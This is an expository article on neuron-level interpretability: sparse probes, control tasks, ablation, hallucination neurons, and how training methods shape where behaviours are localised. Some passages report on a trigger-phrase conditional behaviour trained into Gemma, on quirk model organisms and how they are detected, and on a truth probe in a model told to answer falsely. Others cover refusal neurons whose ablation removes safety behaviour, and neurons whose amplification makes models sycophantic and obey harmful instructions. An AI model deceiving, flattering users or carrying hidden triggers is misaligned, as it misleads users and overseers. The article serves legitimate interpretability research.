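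Finding the best k neurons is hard, since there are about 167 billion ways to choose even three out of 10,000. Researchers therefore usually rank the neurons first, for example by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. Gurnee and colleagues found that in early layers, detecting properties such as the compound "social security" took a combination of several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, though the researchers caution that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron has only one role.

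The result also depends on which examples the probe has to tell apart. If a probe for politicians has to tell their names from random words, a neuron that responds to any person will do well, but if the other examples are names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will do well instead.

### Two nearly identical neurons

Most claims about behaviour neurons come from probes made sparse in a different way, with an L1 penalty. During training, this penalty adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the probe's error, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) instead, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero.

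Suppose neurons A and B are both silent on correct answers, and on hallucinated ones A fires at 1.00 and B at 1.01. The probe needs a total score of 2 to recognise a hallucination. It can get there in several ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | L2 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

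The L1 penalty is lowest when B has all the weight, so the probe lists B as a hallucination neuron and leaves A out. In another sample of answers, A might fire at 1.01 and B at 1.00, and the list would contain only A. The L2 penalty gives the two neurons nearly equal weights in both samples.

*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that if two inputs are identical, the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them, while a strictly convex penalty such as L2 always divides it equally. The paper also notes that, in linear regression with more inputs than observations, the L1 method selects at most as many inputs as there are observations. A short list of neurons is therefore partly a product of the method, and would be short even if thousands of neurons carried the same signal.

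If neurons A and B write equally to the behaviour's direction, ablating only the listed one removes half of their combined contribution. If the listed neuron merely responds to the behaviour and only the other writes to the direction, ablating the listed neuron may remove nothing.

### Readable does not mean used

Two older lines of work show how little a probe's accuracy can mean. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these meaningless tags. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on this control task is the probe's selectivity:

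| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural-network probe can memorise almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about where information is located. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

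*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a control task with random labels does not isolate what the probe itself has learned, because the activations may also contain information that helps with that task, such as which word is present. The control score would reflect the probe alone only if the probe did equally well on any activations.

Researchers still use control tasks, and a good one targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. To control for this, the study shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than the shuffled ones. *Understanding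 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, but the model may still not use that property.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

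| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

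A probe could read where phrases start with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Among four of the six properties studied, grammatical relations were the hardest to read, but removing them did the most damage. This is weak evidence, though, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Across all six properties, how accurately a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much its removal hurt BERT.

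"Not used" applies only to the part of the model and the task that the researchers tested. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, slightly more than removing random directions did.

### Predicting hallucination from a handful of neurons

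Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used sparse probing to look for neurons behind hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact. They asked models trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the size of what it writes relative to the output of its whole block:

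‖mᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖.

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself and, separately, over the rest of the response. An L1 probe then had to pick out the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. The table shows how often probes built on them, and on equally many random neurons, were right about new responses, half of which were hallucinated:

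| Model | Share of all neurons | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Invented things: H-Neurons | Invented things: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
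| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.002% of the neurons is about nine. These neurons predicted hallucination on trivia questions with 70% accuracy, but failed to predict it on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist.

The researchers then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. The trend was not always steady, and in Gemma 3 4B sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. They acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

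The measure of a neuron's output leaves out its direction. A neuron whose output strongly opposes hallucination scores as high as one whose output promotes it equally strongly, so the list cannot show which neurons produce the behaviour. The length of the list also depended on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers chose to balance the probe's accuracy against the model's performance on trivia with the neurons suppressed.

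### Checking the list

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, using questions from trivia, biomedicine and web searches. The probes again detected hallucinations, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random hallucinated response higher than a random correct one (0.5 is chance). Using four to nine of the model's 348,160 neurons, the probes for Gemma 3 4B reached 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedicine and 0.63 on web searches.

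Suppressing the neurons had much smaller effects:

| Share of correct answers | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-Neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-Neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The drops of 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as suppressing the H-Neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from suppressing the H-Neurons. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over hallucination. However, the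 study counted refusals as wrong answers, so if suppression makes a model less likely to answer, that could explain the lower accuracy.

They also ran three checks on the 22 neurons that the probes selected in Gemma, across the three sets of questions:

| Questions | Neurons with a close correlate | Overlap between resampled lists | L1 neurons also at the top of an L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
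| Biomedicine | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 listed neurons had a close correlate, meaning a neuron outside the list whose values had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with theirs. For the second check, the researchers drew new samples from the same data and refitted the probe. They then divided the number of neurons that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either, so two lists of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. In the third check, only 3 of the 22 neurons stayed on the list after a switch from the L1 to the L2 penalty, which is the same pattern as in the example with neurons A and B.

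The selection was not arbitrary, however, because the lists for trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, which would almost never happen by chance. The lists for biomedicine and web searches shared none, yet the probe trained on web searches reached an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedicine. Two separate sets of neurons can evidently track the same signal, as the geometric account predicts.

An earlier test, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), found weaker evidence of a shared signal across six domains in five models. Its probes averaged an AUROC of 0.78 within a domain but only 0.56 across domains, and one trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, much worse than chance. The choice of domains probably explains part of the contrast with Cavus and colleagues, whose three sets all consist of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks such as judging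 the sentiment of financial news, where any wrong label counted as a hallucination. Setting the neurons to zero in three of the models changed the rate of hallucination within a domain by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This does not contradict the original finding about compliance, because Vaddi and Vaddi measured only wrong answers.

### A predictive set and a unique location

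A few neurons can predict a behaviour well even if thousands produce it. Suppose 1,000 neurons follow the same signal, each with independent noise three times as large, and each contributes equally to the behaviour's direction.

| Neurons | Correlation of their average with the signal | Share of the direction that ablating them removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 10% |

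Ten neurons already make a fairly good detector, because averaging cancels most of their noise, but ablating them would change almost nothing. A different ten would detect just as well. Consistent with this, equally small random sets of neurons in Gao and colleagues' table predicted hallucination on trivia with 56 to 68% accuracy.

Good prediction from a small set of neurons is therefore likely under both accounts, so it can't show which is right. To show that the behaviour is located in that set, researchers would have to find the same neurons again in new samples, show that no other set can replace them, and show that ablating them has a larger effect than ablating closely correlated neurons. H-Neurons are clearly predictive, but they mostly fail the first test, and nobody has reported the ablation comparison.

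### Features that a truth probe reads and features that the model uses

A probe can also read information from a direction that the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth direction in Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer falsely about whether statements were true. The direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.98). The researchers split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the truth direction, then by how much a small change in each one shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common.

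They then removed equal-sized sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features near the top of only the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

The 27% figure comes from removing 54 shared features. Removing only 16 of them flipped 13% of answers. The gap between the shared features and the probe's own features was also smaller on new statements. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe's own features flipped 8.5%. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features biased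 the model towards "False" and did not make it more honest.

The study does not reject the geometric account. Ablating the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. What failed was the attempt to explain its effect by listing the features best aligned with it:

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
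| 16 features in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Choosing features by contribution instead of alignment, a comparison still missing for the toxic neurons, nearly tripled the effect.

Tiwari and colleagues left an ordinary logistic probe out of the main analysis because its weights were unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100% at every penalty strength they tried, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely, with an overlap of only 0.07 between the weakest and strongest penalties. The choice of features can therefore be as arbitrary in a dense probe as in a sparse one.

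### Sycophancy is easiest to read after the layers that matter most

Probes can also mislead about depth. The experimenter who copied 17 attention heads between medical models in August 2026 also trained probes for personality traits in a chat model. Pairs of system prompts switched each trait on or off, and a probe at every layer learned to tell the two conditions apart. The probes separated the sycophancy conditions most clearly at layer 21.

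To find out which layers the trait depends on, the experimenter compressed the model one layer at a time, storing each weight in only 2 bits. This damages everything a layer does, so science questions served as a control:

| Compressed part | Sycophantic answers | Loss | Loss on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | – | – |
| Layer 19 | 55% | 42 points | 17 points |
| The MLP block of layer 18 | 44% | 53 points | 25 points |

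Sycophancy lost more than the control only at these two places. Agreeableness and risk-seeking were also easy to read in late layers, but no single layer affected them more than it affected the control. Protecting only the most readable layers would therefore have protected the wrong ones.

The residual stream is a running total of what the layers add, which helps explain the mismatch. If layers 12 to 19 each add a little along the direction, the sum that a probe measures is largest after them. A peak at layer 21 shows where the accumulated signal is clearest but doesn't identify the layers that added it. The probe may also have been detecting the instruction in the system prompt instead of the trait.

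Individual attention heads in layer 19 and groups of 2,368 neurons in layer 18 changed sycophancy by at most 3 points. Setting nine heads and three groups of neurons from across the network to zero together lowered it from 97% to 78%, while the control fell from 98% to 95%. This tentatively favours many small contributions over a few large ones. The results come from one model, a single random seed and about 150 two-choice questions per score. Groups of 2,368 neurons are also too large to rule out a few important neurons whose loss other parts of the model make up for.

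### Why a property stays readable after one direction is removed

In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, a linear probe told sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After an experimenter removed the probe's direction, a new probe still reached 90%, and the model's choice of "he" or "she" hardly changed. Removing a different single direction, chosen to reduce a new probe's accuracy as much as possible, lowered that accuracy to about 50% and affected the pronouns much more. The new probe's 90% accuracy after the first removal therefore did not show that gender is spread over many directions.

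A probe looks for the cleanest separation between two classes, which may not be where they differ most. Suppose the activations have two coordinates:

| Coordinate | Difference between the class averages | Spread within each class | Probe weight (difference / spread²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The best probe relies almost entirely on coordinate 1, where the difference between the averages is small but ten times the spread. Removing the probe's direction leaves coordinate 2 nearly intact. The averages on coordinate 2 are still 4 apart with a spread of 1, so a new probe is right about 98% of the time. If later layers use coordinate 2, the behaviour also stays the same.

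Removing the mean-difference direction, (1, 4) scaled to length one, works better because it makes the two averages coincide, so a new linear probe has no difference in averages to use. This is a good reason to fit a direction for ablation by subtracting averages, as Jalal-Kamali did for clarifying questions, rather than by training a classifier. It also means a failed ablation of a probe's direction is weak evidence against the geometric account.

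A property can also stay readable for other reasons. Related information often predicts it, as mentions of a dress or a beard predict gender. Later layers may write the property back from other token positions. Even when the classes have the same average, a nonlinear probe can still tell them apart if, for example, one is more spread out than the other.

### Using probes before and after an ablation

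The clearest use for a probe is to find out why an ablation changed nothing. Researchers can train one before the ablation and keep it fixed, then train a second on the activations afterwards. If they have ablated a set of neurons and the behaviour hasn't changed, the two probes help to narrow down the reason:

| Original probe | New probe | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Works | The neurons wrote little of what the probe reads |
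| Fails | Works | The information survives in another form, which the model may use |
| Fails | Fails | The behaviour doesn't need this information here, or later layers recover it from elsewhere |

The fixed probe alone cannot distinguish the second row from the third. In the second, ablating more neurons, or a subspace with several dimensions, might still work, but in the third, ablating more neurons from the same place is unlikely to help.

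If a linear probe with enough training examples cannot detect a property at some layer, no single direction there separates the two classes, and ablating a single direction is unlikely to remove the behaviour. But a successful probe only identifies neurons or a direction to test by intervention. It can't show how many neurons produce the behaviour, because neurons that only respond to a signal may have the same activations as neurons that produce it.

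One small experiment is still missing for H-Neurons. Cavus and colleagues suggest choosing control neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Researchers could silence the selected neurons, then only their close correlates, then both groups, and measure compliance each time. If silencing the correlates has as much effect as silencing the selected neurons, the probe has identified only part of a larger group. If only the selected neurons affect compliance, the correlates merely track their activity, and the result would be much better evidence than prediction alone that the behaviour sits in particular neurons.

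## Whether training decides where a behaviour sits

Researchers apply ablation, patching and probing to models that are already trained. If they find that a behaviour sits in a few neurons, the reason may be the behaviour itself, in which case other models should show the same pattern. The reason may also be how that model learned the behaviour, and another training run might have spread it over thousands of neurons. In that case, neither the neuron account nor the direction account would hold in general, and researchers would have to check each model.

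The evidence on safety is mixed. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found nearly the same safety neurons, ranked in nearly the same order, in five training runs, whereas Herring and colleagues found mostly different refusal neurons in base and instruct models. But the five runs differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. They may have agreed because they all started from the same pre-trained model, which already contained the safety neurons.

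Comparing separately pre-trained models is harder because their neurons have no common numbering. Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, along with their input patterns and value vectors, doesn't change the block's output. Neuron 500 in one model therefore has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another.

### A taste for risk as one added vector

One experiment on Gemma 3 12B shows how simple a trained behaviour can be. The researchers used 288 two-choice questions, with some held back for testing, to fine-tune the model to always pick the risky option or always the safe one. In one question, the choice was between a meme certain to get 100 likes and another that would get either 1,000 or none. They froze the original weights and trained adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices.

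With adapters in every layer, the model reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out questions. An adapter on a single MLP block did about as well, and it worked in any of roughly eleven layers. The researchers could therefore choose which of these layers held the behaviour.

To find out what one such adapter had learned, they ran a passage about poetry through the original model and the safe version, and took the difference between the block's outputs at each of about 90 tokens. After the first token, the differences all pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines close to 1. The adapter was adding one fixed vector, whatever the text. The vector aligned with tokens such as "cautious" and "reduction", and pointed away from "thrill".

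The researchers then dropped the adapter and trained only a vector, which gave slightly higher accuracy. Here the behaviour depends on a direction that no neuron produces. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was only about 0.5, so more than one direction can produce the preference.

A fixed vector could produce a conditional behaviour. The researchers trained one to make the model choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger phrase and the safe option otherwise. They added the same vector in both cases, so something else had to detect the trigger. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine where each head looks, the trigger stopped working. Training had changed only the vector, but the condition depended on attention heads whose weights it had not changed. In the medical-advice model, too, the parts whose weights had changed most were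 not the ones that had the largest effect when patched.

### What a rank-1 adapter can write

Some adapters can write only one direction by design. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank. If r is 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for an input x

W′x = Wx + (a·x)b.

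A rank-one adapter adds (a·x)b to a matrix's output, where x is the input, so the change is always a multiple of b. If b = (0.6, 0.8) and two inputs give a·x = 2 and a·x = 5, the output changes by (1.2, 1.6) and (3, 4), which point in the same direction. On an MLP's output matrix, the adapter acts like one extra neuron without a nonlinearity, with b as its value vector. Its design guarantees that its effect lies along one direction, so finding this in an experiment adds no new information. An adapter placed before the nonlinearity is less restricted, because the nonlinearity can turn a shift along one line into changes in many directions.

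The adapters in the Gemma experiment had rank 4, so they could have written along four directions in proportions that varied with the input. One of them instead learned to write a single fixed vector. This is a real finding, but the task may have encouraged it, because the training questions rewarded only a choice between A and B on a single scale from safe to risky.

Models with small adapters show that a behaviour can take the form of one direction, but they are weak evidence that pre-training or full fine-tuning would give it that form. This is because ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once, on far more varied text, and many behaviours compete for the same neurons.

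### The same quirk from seven kinds of training

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of training methods. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show an unusual behaviour. The researchers chose three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the topic is military. They trained each behaviour into two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods. In six, they further trained a finished model on example conversations, documents that mention the behaviour, or preference pairs for DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. In the seventh, they worked the behaviour into the data for OLMo's original DPO stage and reran that stage.

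The researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each model showed the quirk about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the version with integrated training. Any internal differences between the versions are therefore unlikely to come from differences in the strength of the behaviour.

They then tried to discover each quirk from the model's activations on unrelated prompts. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models and 10.8% for models with integrated training. The researchers also made "students" by training a clean model of the other family on the outputs of a quirky one. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases on average for these students, and in 5.6% when the teacher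 had learned its quirk through DPO.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The ranking of methods also differed between quirks and between the two base models.

Equally strong versions of one behaviour can leave very different traces. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the extra training leaves a trace partly because its data are written in an unnatural style, and that students don't inherit this trace. If so, some directions that researchers find by comparing a model before and after narrow fine-tuning may reflect the style of the data more than the behaviour.

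The study measured how easily tools recover a quirk, not which neurons produce it. A quirk that is hard to detect on unrelated prompts might still sit in ten neurons that are active only when a prompt mentions food. Changing the order of the training data had little effect on the scores, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect, so its scores had little room to vary.

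### Spreading safety over more neurons

Some researchers deliberately train models to spread safe behaviour across more neurons, because if it depends on only a few, damage to those neurons can remove it. *SafeNeuron* (Wang et al., 2026) freezes the safety neurons it identifies, so that further training has to build the behaviour in other neurons. The frozen neurons stay active, and the others should maintain the behaviour if the frozen ones are damaged.

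*NeuronGuard* (2026) instead suppresses the most important neurons during training, so that the model has to learn without relying on them. It has to identify these neurons again at intervals, because a set chosen at the start "quickly becomes stale". This suggests that the neurons behind a behaviour can change within a single training run, though part of the change may come from the measurement. *NeuronGuard* ranks neurons by the weights of a classifier, and such rankings can be unstable when several neurons carry the same signal, as happened with the H-Neurons.

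*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar effort and tested the result by ablating safety neurons before and after training. The ablation reduced accuracy on harmless tasks much more after training than before. The paper takes this as a sign of greater redundancy among neurons. But if neurons were more redundant, refusal should survive the ablation, and the loss of general accuracy could equally mean that safety had become entangled with other abilities. Either way, the training changed which neurons the model's safety depends on.

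### Assigning a behaviour to a place in advance

Training can also concentrate a behaviour. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for choosing beforehand which part of a network learns from which data. The network processes every example normally, but when the training algorithm works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, a mask blocks the signal to parts that should not learn from that example. The mask is usually 1 where learning may happen and 0 elsewhere.

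They first applied it to a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The training caused this separation, because the two groups' features overlap heavily: a network trained on one group can encode the other quite well, even though it was not trained on it.

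In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the token "California" to the first coordinate of the residual stream in 13 of the 20 layers. Increasing that coordinate's value then made the model write about California. The coordinate also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed, an effect they call absorption. The result is still a direction, but training has aligned it with a coordinate axis, although the architecture favours no axes in the residual stream. The experiment does not show how many neurons write to that coordinate.

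In a third experiment, the researchers added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, trained it on children's stories, and routed selected tokens from stories about trees and forests to the added neurons. Deleting these neurons removed much of the model's ability to predict such stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing and deletion worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, presumably because the added neurons also absorbed what the model learned from the unlabelled ones. The deletion did some damage to the rest of the model, which the researchers repaired with a little more training.

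Later methods try to reduce this damage and make the separation cleaner. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the original mask still lets some output matrices learn from data that should not affect them, and it blocks the weight updates directly instead. It also switches off the assigned weights during training on all data they were not assigned to, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them, as it must after ablation.

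*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. It trains chosen experts on hazardous knowledge and keeps general text away from them, so developers can remove them later. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses two adapters, one of them removable. When it detects an unwanted behaviour during training, only the removable adapter learns from that example.

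The anatomical account is true of models trained this way because their designers built them to fit it, which is also why ablation works. But the designers have to know which behaviour they want to isolate, and label at least some examples of it, before training.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made models more localised without choosing any behaviour in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many coordinates.

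The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

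The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

The 16-fold difference probably overstates how much more widely dense models spread a behaviour across neurons. Gao and colleagues count residual coordinates as well as neurons as parts of a circuit, which makes dense circuits look large. Including residual coordinates had the same effect on Marks and colleagues' count for verb agreement.

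Other results suggest that sparse and dense models work in similar ways despite their different layouts. One sparse model calculated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

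They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark, then used the map to translate that change into a vector for the dense model. Adding this vector made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The variable held in one coordinate of the sparse model therefore corresponded to a direction in the dense model. This is only preliminary evidence, because the training had encouraged this match and a second example worked less well.

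Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and making them sparser at a fixed size worsens their predictions. Even in sparse models, concepts in harder tasks spread over several neurons that also have other functions. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one, a far larger share than in dense models.

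### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If training alone decided where a behaviour sits, separately trained models should have few similar neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran the same roughly 10 million tokens through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as "Rosetta Neurons" if each is the other's closest match.

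The number of matches grew with the total number of neurons x as

matches = c·xᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

At α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to roughly a fifth. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. Shared neurons were also more selective in larger models, while the other neurons were not. One shared neuron in Pythia 6.9B identified JavaScript functions among functions in six programming languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unshared neuron in the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

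To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues assume that a feature's importance for predicting text falls with its rank r as r^(−β), and that a network has a limited budget for giving features neurons of their own. Let s be the strength of a feature in its best neuron relative to everything else that neuron responds to. The best use of the budget is then

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond it.

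The cutoff r₀ rises with the size of the network. If two networks have the same s for a feature, their best neurons for it should have a correlation of s/(1 + s). With β = 2 and a cutoff at rank 100, about four times as many neurons would move the cutoff to 200:

| Feature's rank | s, smaller model | Correlation | s, larger model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 1.00 |
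| 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In this model, whether a feature has its own neuron depends on how useful it is for the training data and on the size of the network. A feature needed in almost every sentence, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, would get its own neuron early, while a rarer feature would stay spread over many neurons until the network was large enough. Localisation would then be partly predictable, though not from the behaviour or the training alone. The researchers have not yet shown that ordinary training arrives at this optimum.

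They also tested whether the shared neurons matter. In Pythia-160M they set 2,672 of them to zero, 7% of the model's 36,864 neurons, and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to five random sets of other neurons, with equal numbers from each layer. Zeroing the shared neurons worsened the model's predictions far more than zeroing the random sets did.

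The control rules out the neurons' layers as the explanation, but their activity could still explain the result. If shared neurons are usually more active than others, setting them to zero disturbs the network more, whatever they compute. Mean ablation, or a control set of neurons with similar activations, would test this. The experiment also measured only general prediction, so it does not show that any particular behaviour sits in these neurons.

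### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could train the same behaviour into several separately pre-trained models, using full fine-tuning, DPO, a small adapter and data mixed into pre-training. They would adjust each version until it showed the behaviour equally often, as Szablewski and colleagues did. They would then use one procedure on all of them to measure N, the effective number of neurons writing the behaviour's direction, and check the result by ablation. Repeating this for a few other behaviours would show which factor N depends on:

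| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| N differs between behaviours but hardly between training methods | Localisation is a fact about the behaviour |
| N differs between training methods as much as between behaviours | Localisation is a fact about how the model learned |
| N depends mostly on model size and on how common the behaviour is in the data | Localisation follows a rule like the one Dravid and colleagues propose |

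N can be the same in two models even if the neurons that write are different. To check whether the neurons correspond, researchers would have to match them by their activations, as researchers did to find the Rosetta Neurons.

Part of this experiment needs no new training, because Szablewski and colleagues have released their 61 directly trained models, which already show each quirk at similar rates. Measuring N in them would show how much the training method matters for three quirks in two small models, but not for behaviours that models learn during pre-training.
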